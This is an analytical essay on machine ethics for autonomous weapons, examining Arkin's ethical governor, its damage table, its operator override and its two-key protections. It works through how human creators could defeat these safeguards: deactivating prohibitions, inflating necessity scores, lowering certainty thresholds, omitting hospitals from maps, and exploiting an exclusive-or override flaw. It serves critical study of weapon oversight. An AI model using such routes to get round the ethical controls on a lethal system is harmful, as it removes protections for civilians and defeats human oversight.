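# Machine ethics for military robots, and whether it can be trusted when its creators may not act ethically

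## What is proposed, and who has to be trusted

Machine ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence research on making machines choose their actions by moral or legal rules. Since the mid-2000s, some of this research has aimed at military robots that will not carry out unlawful attacks. Most of this military work concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some of it also applies to decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide.

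Suppose a robot on patrol detects an enemy mortar crew next to a hospital and holds its fire. It does so because a programmer wrote a rule against firing near hospitals, a staff officer marked this hospital on the robot's map, and the unit that sent the robot out left the rule switched on. If any of these people had acted otherwise, the same robot would have fired. Its creators, broadly defined as everyone whose choices shape its conduct, include designers, operators, commanders and the institutions that buy and deploy it. Whether the robot can be trusted depends partly on whether they can, and critics have raised this as an objection to machine ethics for weapons.

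### Machines that are safe by design and machines that reason about rules

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines by how ethics enters into their operation. The weakest kind only has ethical consequences, as a digital watch does when it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design. For example, a cash machine checks that funds are available and limits daily withdrawals, and an aircraft has an alarm for when the ground is too close. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to particular situations and find a reasonable resolution when those principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought research should aim for explicit ethical agents, and one reason he gave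 was the use of drones and "battle bots" around civilians.

In this scheme, a landmine that deactivates itself after thirty days would be an implicit ethical agent, and a robot that compares each proposed shot with a coded version of the law would be an explicit one. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the few working explicit systems and noted that researchers generally credit the first to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech. That system, the ethical governor, is a software component that checks each proposed lethal action and blocks those that break its rules. It is a modest example of Moor's explicit category because it applies the rules its programmers supply and cannot judge them.

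Moor was aware that the same mechanisms can serve bad ends. The cash machine, one of his implicit agents, has a virtue built in, and its unethical counterpart is a computer that a virus has configured to send spam. He offers no such counterpart for explicit agents, but a machine that reasons faultlessly from bad rules would be one. He also asks why engineers could not build robots to resist temptation and self-interest, so that they would be "automatically more like angels than we are". The suggestion is somewhat persuasive for soldiers, since fear and anger in combat do lead to crimes, but it does not address the temptations of the people who write the rules and give the orders.

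### The rules a military robot would have to apply

Those rules come mostly from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists, in order, the main checks on an attack. The weapon and tactic must be lawful. The target must be a combatant, a fighter, a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, or a military objective. Incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions.

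Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls it the basic rule governing attacks, and it applies at all times. Under this rule, the robot may fire at the mortar crew but not at the nurses.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) defines it as a ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A bomb that destroyed the mortar and a full ward behind it would very probably break this rule, even though the mortar is a lawful target.

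An act is militarily necessary if it is needed to achieve a legitimate military aim. According to the ICRC's *Military necessity*, the only such aim in an armed conflict is to weaken the other side's military capacity, and necessity never excuses what the law otherwise prohibits. Burning down an empty farmhouse that the enemy does not use is not militarily necessary, because it does not weaken the enemy's military capacity. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* reports that military necessity has no authoritative international definition, although lawyers agree on its main components.

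Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how soldiers may use force in a mission, and they can be stricter than the law. A commander might forbid all fire within 500 metres of a hospital for a week, including shots that the law would permit. These orders change from mission to mission, so a robot can follow them only if somebody can load new ones. A robot with permanently fixed rules would therefore be of little use to an army.

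A programmer can begin to write distinction and rules of engagement as lists, zones and categories. Proportionality is harder, because the treaties give no figure for "excessive" civilian harm. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and concluded that attempts to turn the law of war and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed. They found no practical method for reproducing the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires. The law leaves that judgement to commanders, and according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the legality of an attack depends on an "honest evaluation" of what they knew when they planned it. The law of war therefore already depends on people being honest. A machine that weighs civilian harm against military advantage would still depend on this, because somebody has to choose the weights, possibly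 in an office months before the attack.

### The objection

*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (2021) treats the ethical systems inside robots and the ethics of the people who design and use them as separate topics. The objection to machine ethics for weapons is that success with the robots is worth little without the people. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, supply its main premise, although their own aim was to say how engineers might build ethical machines. People have a primarily internal motive to behave ethically, they argue, even if incentives and punishments reinforce it. A machine's motive is wholly external and comes from designers, users and regulators. The argument can then run as follows:

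1. A machine's ethical conduct depends on its rules, on its settings, and on whether the ethical software is running. People control all of these.
2. Some of those people may choose badly.
3. The machine has no moral standard apart from the one they gave it, so it will apply bad rules as faithfully as good ones.
4. Therefore the presence of ethical software is not enough reason to trust the machine. Anyone who trusts it also needs a reason to trust the people who control it, or the checks on them.

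A defender of machine ethics could propose that honest designers lock a finished machine's rules so that no later user could alter them. This would guard against a dishonest commander, but it would give the designers complete control over the rules, and it would conflict with the need to load new rules of engagement.

The conclusion is also narrower than critics sometimes suggest. It applies when ethical software is a state's reason for fielding a weapon that it would otherwise have kept out of service. That decision depends on how people will act in the future, which no software can guarantee. The argument does not show that a weapon with ethical software is worse than the same weapon without it, because a rule that somebody might switch off still works while it is left on.

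In the designer version of the objection, the rules themselves are at fault. An abstract legal term has many possible readings, and as Charisi and colleagues point out, a programmer can implement it only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. If "hospital" in the code means a building on an official list, a clinic in a school gymnasium has no protection. Machine learning does not avoid the problem, because somebody still decides which features of the data the system uses, and that decision is already to some extent a choice of moral theory. These choices matter more than any single soldier's, since one bad rule reaches every robot that runs the software. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* concludes that society needs ethical roboticists at least as much as ethical robots.

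In the operator version, the rules are good and the problem lies with the people who use the machine. They may leave the hospital off the map, set the threshold for acceptable harm too high, or use an override to set aside the ethical software's decision. Charisi and colleagues consider several arrangements for civilian machines. The user of a care robot might choose its ethics settings, perhaps from a few presets, while the law might fix those of a driverless car. They also describe how safeguards can erode without any plan to remove them. In their example, children discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it, the delays annoy the passengers, and someone eventually disables the safeguard. Soldiers whose robot kept declining shots they believed to be lawful would have a much stronger motive to disable its safeguards.

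In the institutional version, an army, a ministry or a government changes the rules or drops them, perhaps because a war is going badly. Regulators are supposed to oversee designers and users, but with weapons the state is often the customer, the user and the regulator at once. Charisi and colleagues themselves list militaries and governments among those that might deliberately build malevolent AI. They want a machine's ethics to be readable by the people who certify it and those who investigate accidents. This would be hard to achieve for a weapon, since Cools and Maathuis note that states may be reluctant to share details of such systems even with allies. Outsiders might therefore learn of a changed rule only from its effects. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who co-wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, raised a related objection, that the people who build and use Arkin's governor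 have a conflict of interest.

Some other objections to autonomous weapons would stand even if every creator were honest and careful. One is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Another, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made well known, is that nobody can fairly bear responsibility for what such weapons do. A third is that killing by machine violates human dignity, however accurate the machine. Progress on these objections does not settle the one about creators, and can even strengthen it, because a robot that tells civilians from fighters perfectly would be very useful to a commander who wanted to attack civilians.

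### Error, dishonesty and disagreement

People can "choose badly" in different ways, and only some of them are unethical. Moor gives an example of simple error, an imaginary "Goodman agent" that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It works well until the end of 1999 and then does harm that nobody intended. In the hospital case, the staff officer who works from last year's map makes an error, but an officer who knows where the hospital is and leaves it off the map to keep a target available is dishonest.

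Two conscientious officers may also sincerely disagree, looking at the same mortar and the same ward, over whether the expected deaths are excessive. Moral philosophy will not settle the question because, as Dennis and Fisher observe, there is no consensus on the nature of morality, on the key moral values, or on how to decide between competing rules in a specific context. Societies disagree with one another too, and Charisi and colleagues warn of "cultural imperialism" when a machine supplied by one society applies that society's ethics in another with different views.

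A rough way to tell error, dishonesty and sincere disagreement apart is to show the person the consequence of their choice. Someone who made an error will want to correct it, a dishonest person will try to hide it, and a person who sincerely disagrees will defend it openly. An observer can't tell which it was from the robot's behaviour, because the robot fires on the hospital in the same way whether the officer had an old map, a bad motive, or a permissive but honest view of proportionality.

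Error, dishonesty and disagreement also need different remedies, and engineering mainly supplies the one for error. Formal verification, a mathematical analysis of whether a system meets its stated requirements, can reveal that the code does not follow the rule, but not that the rule is wrong. Testing may show that a robot fires on clinics missing from the official list, if the testers think of clinics and report what they find. The useful safeguard against dishonesty is an inspector who does not answer to the people being inspected. Disagreement requires someone with the authority to decide and, in a democracy, presumably some public account of the decision. A programme that treats every bad outcome as a technical fault will therefore look more successful than it is.

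### Trust in performance and trust in conduct

The word "trust" also combines different meanings. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust.

Wood gives the example of an opaque targeting system, whose inner workings its users cannot follow. It may find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them every time without taking account of nearby civilians. Such a system would earn full performance trust but give no grounds for moral trust. A rival system may be more ethical if it strikes less often because of features meant to limit civilian harm. Trust also depends on the mission, so a regular unit at war with a comparable army may trust a highly lethal drone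 that a peacekeeping force would rightly distrust.

Wood thinks a machine can, up to a point, earn moral trust through its record. If a system always showed restraint when targets were unclear or when it expected high civilian harm, observers might reasonably call it ethical, though the word is awkward for a machine. He adds that opacity need not prevent this, because people trust one another despite being opaque to one another. The comparison is limited because a person with a long record of restraint has habits and convictions that a new order does not simply erase, while the robot's record belongs to the configuration that somebody tested. If an operator raises the threshold for acceptable harm or deletes a hospital from the map, the robot looks the same from outside, but its record describes a different configuration.

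Sincerity is harder still. Wood finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere at all, since users may see programmed signs of sincerity as mere programming. He does think a system with built-in restraint may show that the people who deploy it sincerely respect the laws of war. Moral trust in the machine is then, in large part, trust in its creators. Cools and Maathuis hold that reliability and predictability are enough for trust if the weapon is a mere tool, and that only a moral agent would have to meet a higher threshold. But if the weapon is a tool, the moral questions are about whoever is using it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reproduces principles from 2010 in which a group of British researchers took that view of robots in general, holding that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. The researchers also held that nobody should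 design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security", which leaves military robots to the judgement of states.

Wood's own proposal is that soldiers act as handlers of such systems, much as a dog handler does with a combat dog. Handlers would take part in the system's training, try to trick or break it, learn when it is liable to fail, halt a strike that looks unlawful, and carry responsibility for the outcome. This seems a sound way to guard against error, but it offers much less protection against a handler who wants the unlawful strike, or against the headquarters that gives the handler orders. Wood assumes throughout that the systems in use meet the demands of the law of war by design. That is a fair assumption in an essay on teamwork between soldiers and machines, but it is in doubt when the creators may not be acting ethically, and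 a handler's familiarity with the machine cannot remove that doubt.

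## The ethical governor: software that blocks unlawful attacks

The ethical governor was an early attempt at the kind of lawful design that Wood assumes. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype in 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. The prototype ran in a simulator, but its published rules are detailed enough to trace a decision from proposed attack to outcome and to see which parts of that decision people made beforehand.

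### Arkin's case for ethical robots

Arkin's argument starts from how soldiers behave. If soldiers under stress often break the law of war, a robot can be an improvement without being perfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin does not expect autonomous weapons to behave perfectly but is "convinced that they can perform more ethically than human soldiers". He also assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots.

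He gives six reasons why robots might do better:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its sensors may eventually be better than human senses on a battlefield.
- Engineers can build it without fear or anger.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
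- It can combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person can.
- In a mixed team with soldiers, it could watch for abuses and report them, and its presence might discourage them.

Arkin acknowledges that several of these points are forecasts about technology. The point about self-protection is stronger because it holds for any machine an army is willing to lose. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint has a reason to fire at a car that does not slow down, but a robot could let it come closer.

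Arkin also collects explanations for why troops commit war crimes, some of which support his case better than others. Some concern the soldiers themselves, such as a desire for revenge after heavy losses, frustration, immaturity and poor training. A robot would not feel vengeful or frustrated. Others concern the soldiers' superiors: unclear orders, weak leadership when commanders change too often, and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would still receive the unclear orders, and the pressure for a body count would fall on whoever sets its limits. Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, collective punishment and strategic usefulness, and observes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a government that wanted to punish a population could still use the machine to do it.

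### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The survey team worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a reply to Congress. It collected answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Harben (2007) notes in an Army press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, that this was the first such team to examine the ethical behaviour of US troops.

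About 10% of the respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily destroying Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report this as soldiers without them.

The answers about attitudes were bleaker. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports the same result. The Associated Press (2007) reported that 36% of soldiers and 39% of Marines would allow torture to get important information. Arkin adds that 17% of all respondents would treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. Despite their ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to.

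Most of Arkin's figures agree with the Army's own accounts, but his figures for soldiers' willingness to report a comrade are higher than those in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, a survey study in *The Lancet* by Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011). Arkin writes that 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, which implies that 55% would. The *Lancet* study found that 44% would (581 of 1,320). For needless damage to private property, Arkin reports that 43% would report a comrade, while the study found 31%. The cause of the difference is unclear, but the lower *Lancet* figures would strengthen Arkin's point.

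The Army surveyed troops again in 2007, and the U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) reported that unethical behaviour was largely unchanged from 2006. The 2006 results were therefore probably not due to an unusually bad year.

It is less certain that stress causes the abuse. The Department of Defense told Congress that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to ethics violations, and thought it more likely that soldiers feel guilt or depression after what they have done. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical behaviour most strongly, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they accounted for combat. This is enough for Arkin's argument, which depends only on soldiers behaving worse in heavy combat, whether or not they are ill.

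The survey does not, however, give a standard for a robot to beat, because the governor deals only with lethal force and none of the behaviours that Warner and colleagues list from the survey is a killing. Attitudes are also an uncertain guide to conduct. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the acting surgeon general emphasised that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating noncombatants, though it may be right about torture. Showing that a robot does better than soldiers would require knowing how often soldiers carry out unlawful attacks in comparable situations.

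Soldiers can also improve with training. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders taught a session of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from war films. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study relied on self-reports and had no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers had just learned which answers their leaders wanted. Even so, robots should be compared with well-trained soldiers, and this training costs much less than a robot.

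### From a proposed attack to a decision

The governor is an add-on that sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after the device that regulates a steam engine. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he told Weng (2017) that it is one of four ethical components in his wider architecture. Another component builds limits into each of the robot's behaviours before the behaviour proposes an action. The ethical adaptor makes the robot less likely to fire again after an attack has done more damage than it predicted, as guilt might in a person. The responsibility advisor deals with the human operators. The governor comes last and makes a second check on every lethal action.

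In Arkin's notation, ρ is the action the robot proposes and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all unethical lethal actions. The governor has to ensure that ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub> for every action the robot carries out. If a proposed action belongs to that set, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the robot does not fire.

The prototype reaches this result in six steps:

1. The behavioural controller, which runs the robot's ordinary conduct, proposes a lethal action.
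2. An evidence generator turns data from the sensors, the map and the mission orders into short logical statements, such as "target within kill zone". It does this afresh for each proposal.
3. A reasoning engine loads all the active constraints and compares the forbidding ones with the evidence. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. The engine then checks the obliging constraints. If none of them applies, the governor also blocks the attack.
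5. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of civilian harm. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.
6. A gate between the controller and the weapons lets the attack through or suppresses it. After a suppression, the robot's planning software receives the constraint that caused it, so that the robot or its commander can change the plan, and the robot carries on with its mission.

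The target's classification must also be sufficiently certain. The robot's perception software assigns a certainty λ to each object it classifies, for example "combatant, 0.92", and somebody sets a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, although it could move to get a better view.

The core of the design is the rule in the third and fourth steps. If C<sub>F</sub> is the set of active forbidding constraints and C<sub>O</sub> the set of active obliging ones, a lethal action can go ahead only if:

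- every constraint in C<sub>F</sub> is false, and
- at least one constraint in C<sub>O</sub> is true.

The second condition is stricter than the law of war, under which a soldier may attack a lawful target or leave it alone. A robot whose operators have loaded no obligations will never fire, so deleting an obligation makes the robot more cautious. Deleting a prohibition makes it more dangerous, because a robot with no active prohibitions automatically meets the first condition.

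Missing evidence has a similar effect. If a hospital is not on the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the evidence generator produces no statement that the target is near a hospital. The rule protecting hospitals then does not apply, and the governor treats the attack as if no hospital were nearby.

### The fields of one constraint

Each constraint is a small record. One that the researchers wrote to protect cultural landmarks looks like this, with the full description in paraphrase:

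| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The general format has one more field, which sorts constraints by legal principle so that the engine can apply them in order. If a constraint's activity field is set to inactive, the constraint has no effect on the mission. The governor keeps constraints from the law of war in a long-term memory that is the same for every mission, and constraints from the rules of engagement in a short-term memory that changes with each mission. Changes to the long-term memory need two-key permission.

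The origin and the two descriptions are for human readers, and the software does not use them to make its decision. In this example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form protects more by forbidding attacks on any identified target near such property. A programmer could just as easily write a logical form that protects less than the description indicates, and an officer who read only the description would not notice.

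### Two simulated attacks

The researchers published two test scenarios in detail. In both, a simulated drone flies a set route and attacks enemy forces it finds. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It may attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. One zone contains a cemetery, and the other an apartment building and a hospital. There are no known high-priority targets in the area, so the researchers set military necessity at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also had the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

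In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes to attack them. The evidence generator produces statements that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The first and last statements together make the landmark prohibition true. One true prohibition is enough to block an attack, so the governor suppresses it without considering obligations or proportionality, and the drone flies on.

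This depends on somebody having classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. If the map had shown it as open ground, the prohibition that saved the mourners would not have applied. An enemy who learned of the rule would also have a good reason to meet in cemeteries, which would give the drone's own side a good reason to deactivate the rule.

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. The hospital is a short distance west, the apartment building is to the north and a taxi is standing to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does apply. Both conditions of the rule therefore hold, so the collateral damage estimator starts its search.

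The estimator uses a list of weapon data. Against a small convoy, the GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of success and can harm noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away. The Hellfire has a 20% chance of success and a radius of 20 feet. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, and tries each release position that would destroy the convoy. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because that would be too much harm for a target of this priority. It then finds a position that spares both buildings. No position rules out civilian casualties, and the governor permits the attack even though someone in the taxi may die.

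In the published algorithm, the estimator stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. It looks for the least harmful way to drop the bomb but does not check whether a Hellfire would do less harm. A Hellfire, with a radius of 20 feet, might well have spared the taxi, but it would probably have failed to destroy the convoy. A commander who must take all feasible precautions would want to see the two weapons compared before deciding.

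### The damage table

The estimator decides how much harm is acceptable by looking it up in a table. Military necessity here is the priority that a person has given the target, not the legal principle of the same name. The prototype used these values:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
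| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Now suppose the convoy is in a narrower street, where every release position that would destroy it causes medium collateral damage, whichever weapon the drone uses. With a necessity of 2, the table forbids this much damage and the governor suppresses the attack. If an officer raises the necessity to 3, the table permits the same damage and the governor allows the attack, although the code, the constraints and the table are unchanged. The officer may have learned that the convoy carries something important, or may simply want it destroyed, and the governor responds the same way in both cases.

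In the researchers' own scenario, lowering the targets' necessity rating from 2 to 1 would have changed the governor's decision. The table permits no collateral damage at a necessity of 1, and no release position could rule out casualties, so the governor would have rejected the bomb. The people in the taxi are therefore at risk because somebody rated the mission's targets at 2.

The hospital is safer than the apartment building because a prohibition protects the hospital at every level of necessity. Only the table protects the apartment building, and it permits more damage as the target's necessity rises. At a necessity of 5, it permits any amount. The estimator would still look for the least harmful release position for the weapon it was using, but if the best available position destroyed the apartment building, the table would still allow the attack. An officer could therefore remove the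 table's limit on civilian harm by rating every target at 5.

The prototype uses this table to handle proportionality, which the law leaves to the honest judgement of commanders. People make that judgement, not the governor. Whoever fills in the table decides in advance how much harm each priority can justify, and whoever rates the targets decides which row applies. Somebody must also decide how many deaths count as "low" or "medium".

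### What people have to supply

Arkin confirmed to Weng that a human being assigns the military necessity. The governor depends on several other human decisions as well:

| Value | What it controls | What a bad value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Which attacks the governor forbids or requires | Leave a protected place without protection |
| Active flags | Which constraints count on this mission | Remove a prohibition without deleting it |
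| Certainty thresholds | How sure the robot must be about a target | Let through doubtful targets |
| Necessity scores | Which row of the damage table applies | Make more civilian harm acceptable |
| Damage table | How much harm each priority justifies | Permit excessive harm on every mission |
| Map | Where kill zones, hospitals and landmarks are | Hide a hospital, or put a village in a kill zone |
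| Weapon data | How much harm the estimator predicts | Hide casualties outside an understated blast radius |

The certainty thresholds are easy to overlook because they look like a technical setting. Suppose the recognition software is well calibrated, so that it is right nine times out of ten when it reports a certainty of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, on average at most one in ten accepted targets will be a mistake. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.7, up to three in ten may be. An officer whose drone keeps declining to attack probable fighters would be tempted to lower the threshold, and could do so without changing any rule about civilians.

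Lawyers and programmers would write the governor's constraints from the law of war, perhaps years before a battle, while a unit's staff would set the thresholds and necessity scores shortly before a mission. An inspector who certified the constraints at the factory would therefore have seen only part of what determines whether the robot fires.

Writing the values down does make them easier to investigate. Commanders have always had to decide how certain they need to be and how many civilian deaths a target is worth, often without recording their decisions. In the governor these decisions are numbers, and an investigator can ask why a convoy had a score of 3. Arkin makes the related point that decisions based on logical rules can be explained to a human being in a way that a neural network's decisions cannot. The prototype has text fields that show an operator why it permitted or suppressed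 an attack. But the explanation can refer only to the values in the governor. If an officer inflated a necessity score, the explanation would accurately show that the damage was acceptable for a target of that score. Only someone with access to the mission settings and enough independence to question them could discover the problem.

### What the prototype assumes

The two scenarios show that the logic works as written. Both were run in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions, using weapon data and a damage table that the researchers described as hypothetical, so the results do not show how a real drone would perform. The tests also did not compare the governor with human soldiers, so they do not test Arkin's claim that robots could behave better.

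The researchers' largest assumption was that a robot could accurately tell legitimate targets from civilians, and report how certain it was, despite the confusion of battle. The governor acts on that information and cannot check it independently. If the software confidently mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters, the governor may permit the attack even though every later step works correctly. Arkin himself lists better recognition among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning international law into a form that machines can use.

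Recognition is hardest where fighters do not wear uniforms. The Department of Defense made this point about Iraq, where fighters mixed with the civilian population. Arkin seems to agree, since he told Weng that such systems should be used only in high-intensity combat or wars between states, not in modern counter-insurgency. This creates a difficulty for his argument, because the survey he uses to show how badly soldiers behave comes from Iraq, the kind of war in which he would not use the robot. His other evidence, including histories of atrocities in both world wars, does not show how often soldiers would break the law in a present-day war between states, or whether a robot would do so less often.

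### What became of the design

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that Arkin proposed the project to the Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. The first year went to a survey of opinion on lethal robots, the second to designing the software, and the third to building and testing it. Arkin called the project "a hard sell". The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department, and he thought this might reflect how enthusiastic the department was about the subject. He said that researchers in his position hand in their work and get little or no feedback.

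The project ended around 2010. In 2017, Arkin told Weng that the system "was not intended to be fielded" and that he hoped others would use its core ideas. He said the software would cover only the laws of war relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. It would not learn during a mission, because it might then begin to widen its own definition of a target. These limits make the design more plausible but less able to reduce civilian deaths in war as a whole.

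Arkin's group has since adapted the governor for health care. People with early Parkinson's disease can lose the ability to show emotion in their faces, which may damage their relationship with their caregiver. In the new version, a robot watches the two of them and intervenes if, for example, they start shouting at each other. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the law of war. By 2017, the researchers were testing it with people aged 50 or over, but not yet with patients.

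There seems to be no public record of any military adopting the governor, so nobody can say from experience how commanders would fill in the damage table during a war, or how long they would leave an inconvenient prohibition active.

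## The operator's override and the record of who is responsible

People can get around the governor by deactivating a prohibition before a mission. Arkin's architecture also lets them overrule it during an attack, through the responsibility advisor. The advisor shows operators what the robot may do, prompts them to accept responsibility for it, and records any override. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a partial prototype from 2009 in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. They wanted to make clear who is responsible if the robot acts unethically after somebody overrides the governor, or does so unintentionally because its rules are deficient or somebody applied them badly.

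### Accepting responsibility before the mission

The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these against a military network, for which the researchers used a stand-in server.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library that a commander has already approved.
3. The screen shows the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time. The operator confirms each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws that applied to them.
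4. The screen shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these as well.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the constraints to the governor.

Under the full design, operators should learn more, including why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot will recognise combatants, and how it will keep its response proportionate. They should also read what ethicists thought of similar past missions. Other people accept responsibility earlier, including those who write the rules of engagement and the programmers who turn those rules into code.

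The operator sees every obligation but only the new prohibitions, and the design relies on them to remember the rest from training. Reading a rule that protects hospitals also wouldn't reveal that someone had left a hospital off the map. The operator's acceptance may not be freely given either, since a junior operator under orders to fly the mission can't easily refuse to type their name.

The evidence that the advisor works is thin. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and set up two missions, the funeral in the cemetery and one based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who were told to kill a wounded man. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), accordingly describes the advisor as "prototyped and demonstrated". His group had not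 yet tested whether its advice makes operators more likely to obey the law, and left that to further experiments.

### Stopping an attack and releasing a blocked one

An override reverses a single value in the software, the permission to fire:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot does not fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
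| Fire | No | The robot fires |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately by withdrawing permission at the console, without needing a second person or reading an explanation first. Arkin and colleagues compare this to an emergency stop. People can still die as a result, for example if the robot was defending soldiers under fire, but withdrawing permission cannot make the robot attack anyone.

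Releasing a blocked attack takes much longer. The screen lists every prohibition the attack would violate and explains each one, and the operator can ask to see the text of the law. The operator has to tick each violation separately, and a second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must authorise the override with a separate code. The two messages have to arrive in the correct order, and neither may come from the platform that launches the robot. The software then notifies legal counsel in the US military and "International Authorities", which Arkin and colleagues do not name. If violations remain when the operator is about to fire, another warning appears, so the operator in effect has to pull the trigger twice.

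The reason for allowing an override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that leaders might override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues think only a human should make that decision. They generally advise against such overrides, and suggest it may be wise to leave the option out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

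As published, the override is an exclusive-or operation that reverses the governor's decision, whether that decision is to permit or forbid an attack. This could be dangerous because the governor reconsiders every proposed attack. If an operator used the override to stop one attack and left it in force, and the governor then blocked the next one, the override would turn that block into permission to fire. A real weapon would need separate commands for stopping and permitting an attack, which would also suit the different levels of authorisation.

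In Arkin's terms, a robot released by an override is no longer autonomous and becomes an extension of the soldier, so the people who authorised the override accept full responsibility. Heller (2023) quotes a US Defense Department directive from the same year that classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if operators can override it.

### What two keys can prevent

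The governor's stored law-of-war rules also have two-key protection, so that no single person can change them, whether by mistake, in anger or with a stolen code. This also means that every change has at least one witness.

The rule can't stop two key holders who both want the change, because the software can check that their codes are valid but not their reasons. The operator and the immediate superior are a particularly weak pair for overrides, because one takes orders from the other and both want the mission to succeed. A military lawyer from outside the unit would be a more independent second key holder, though still a member of the same service.

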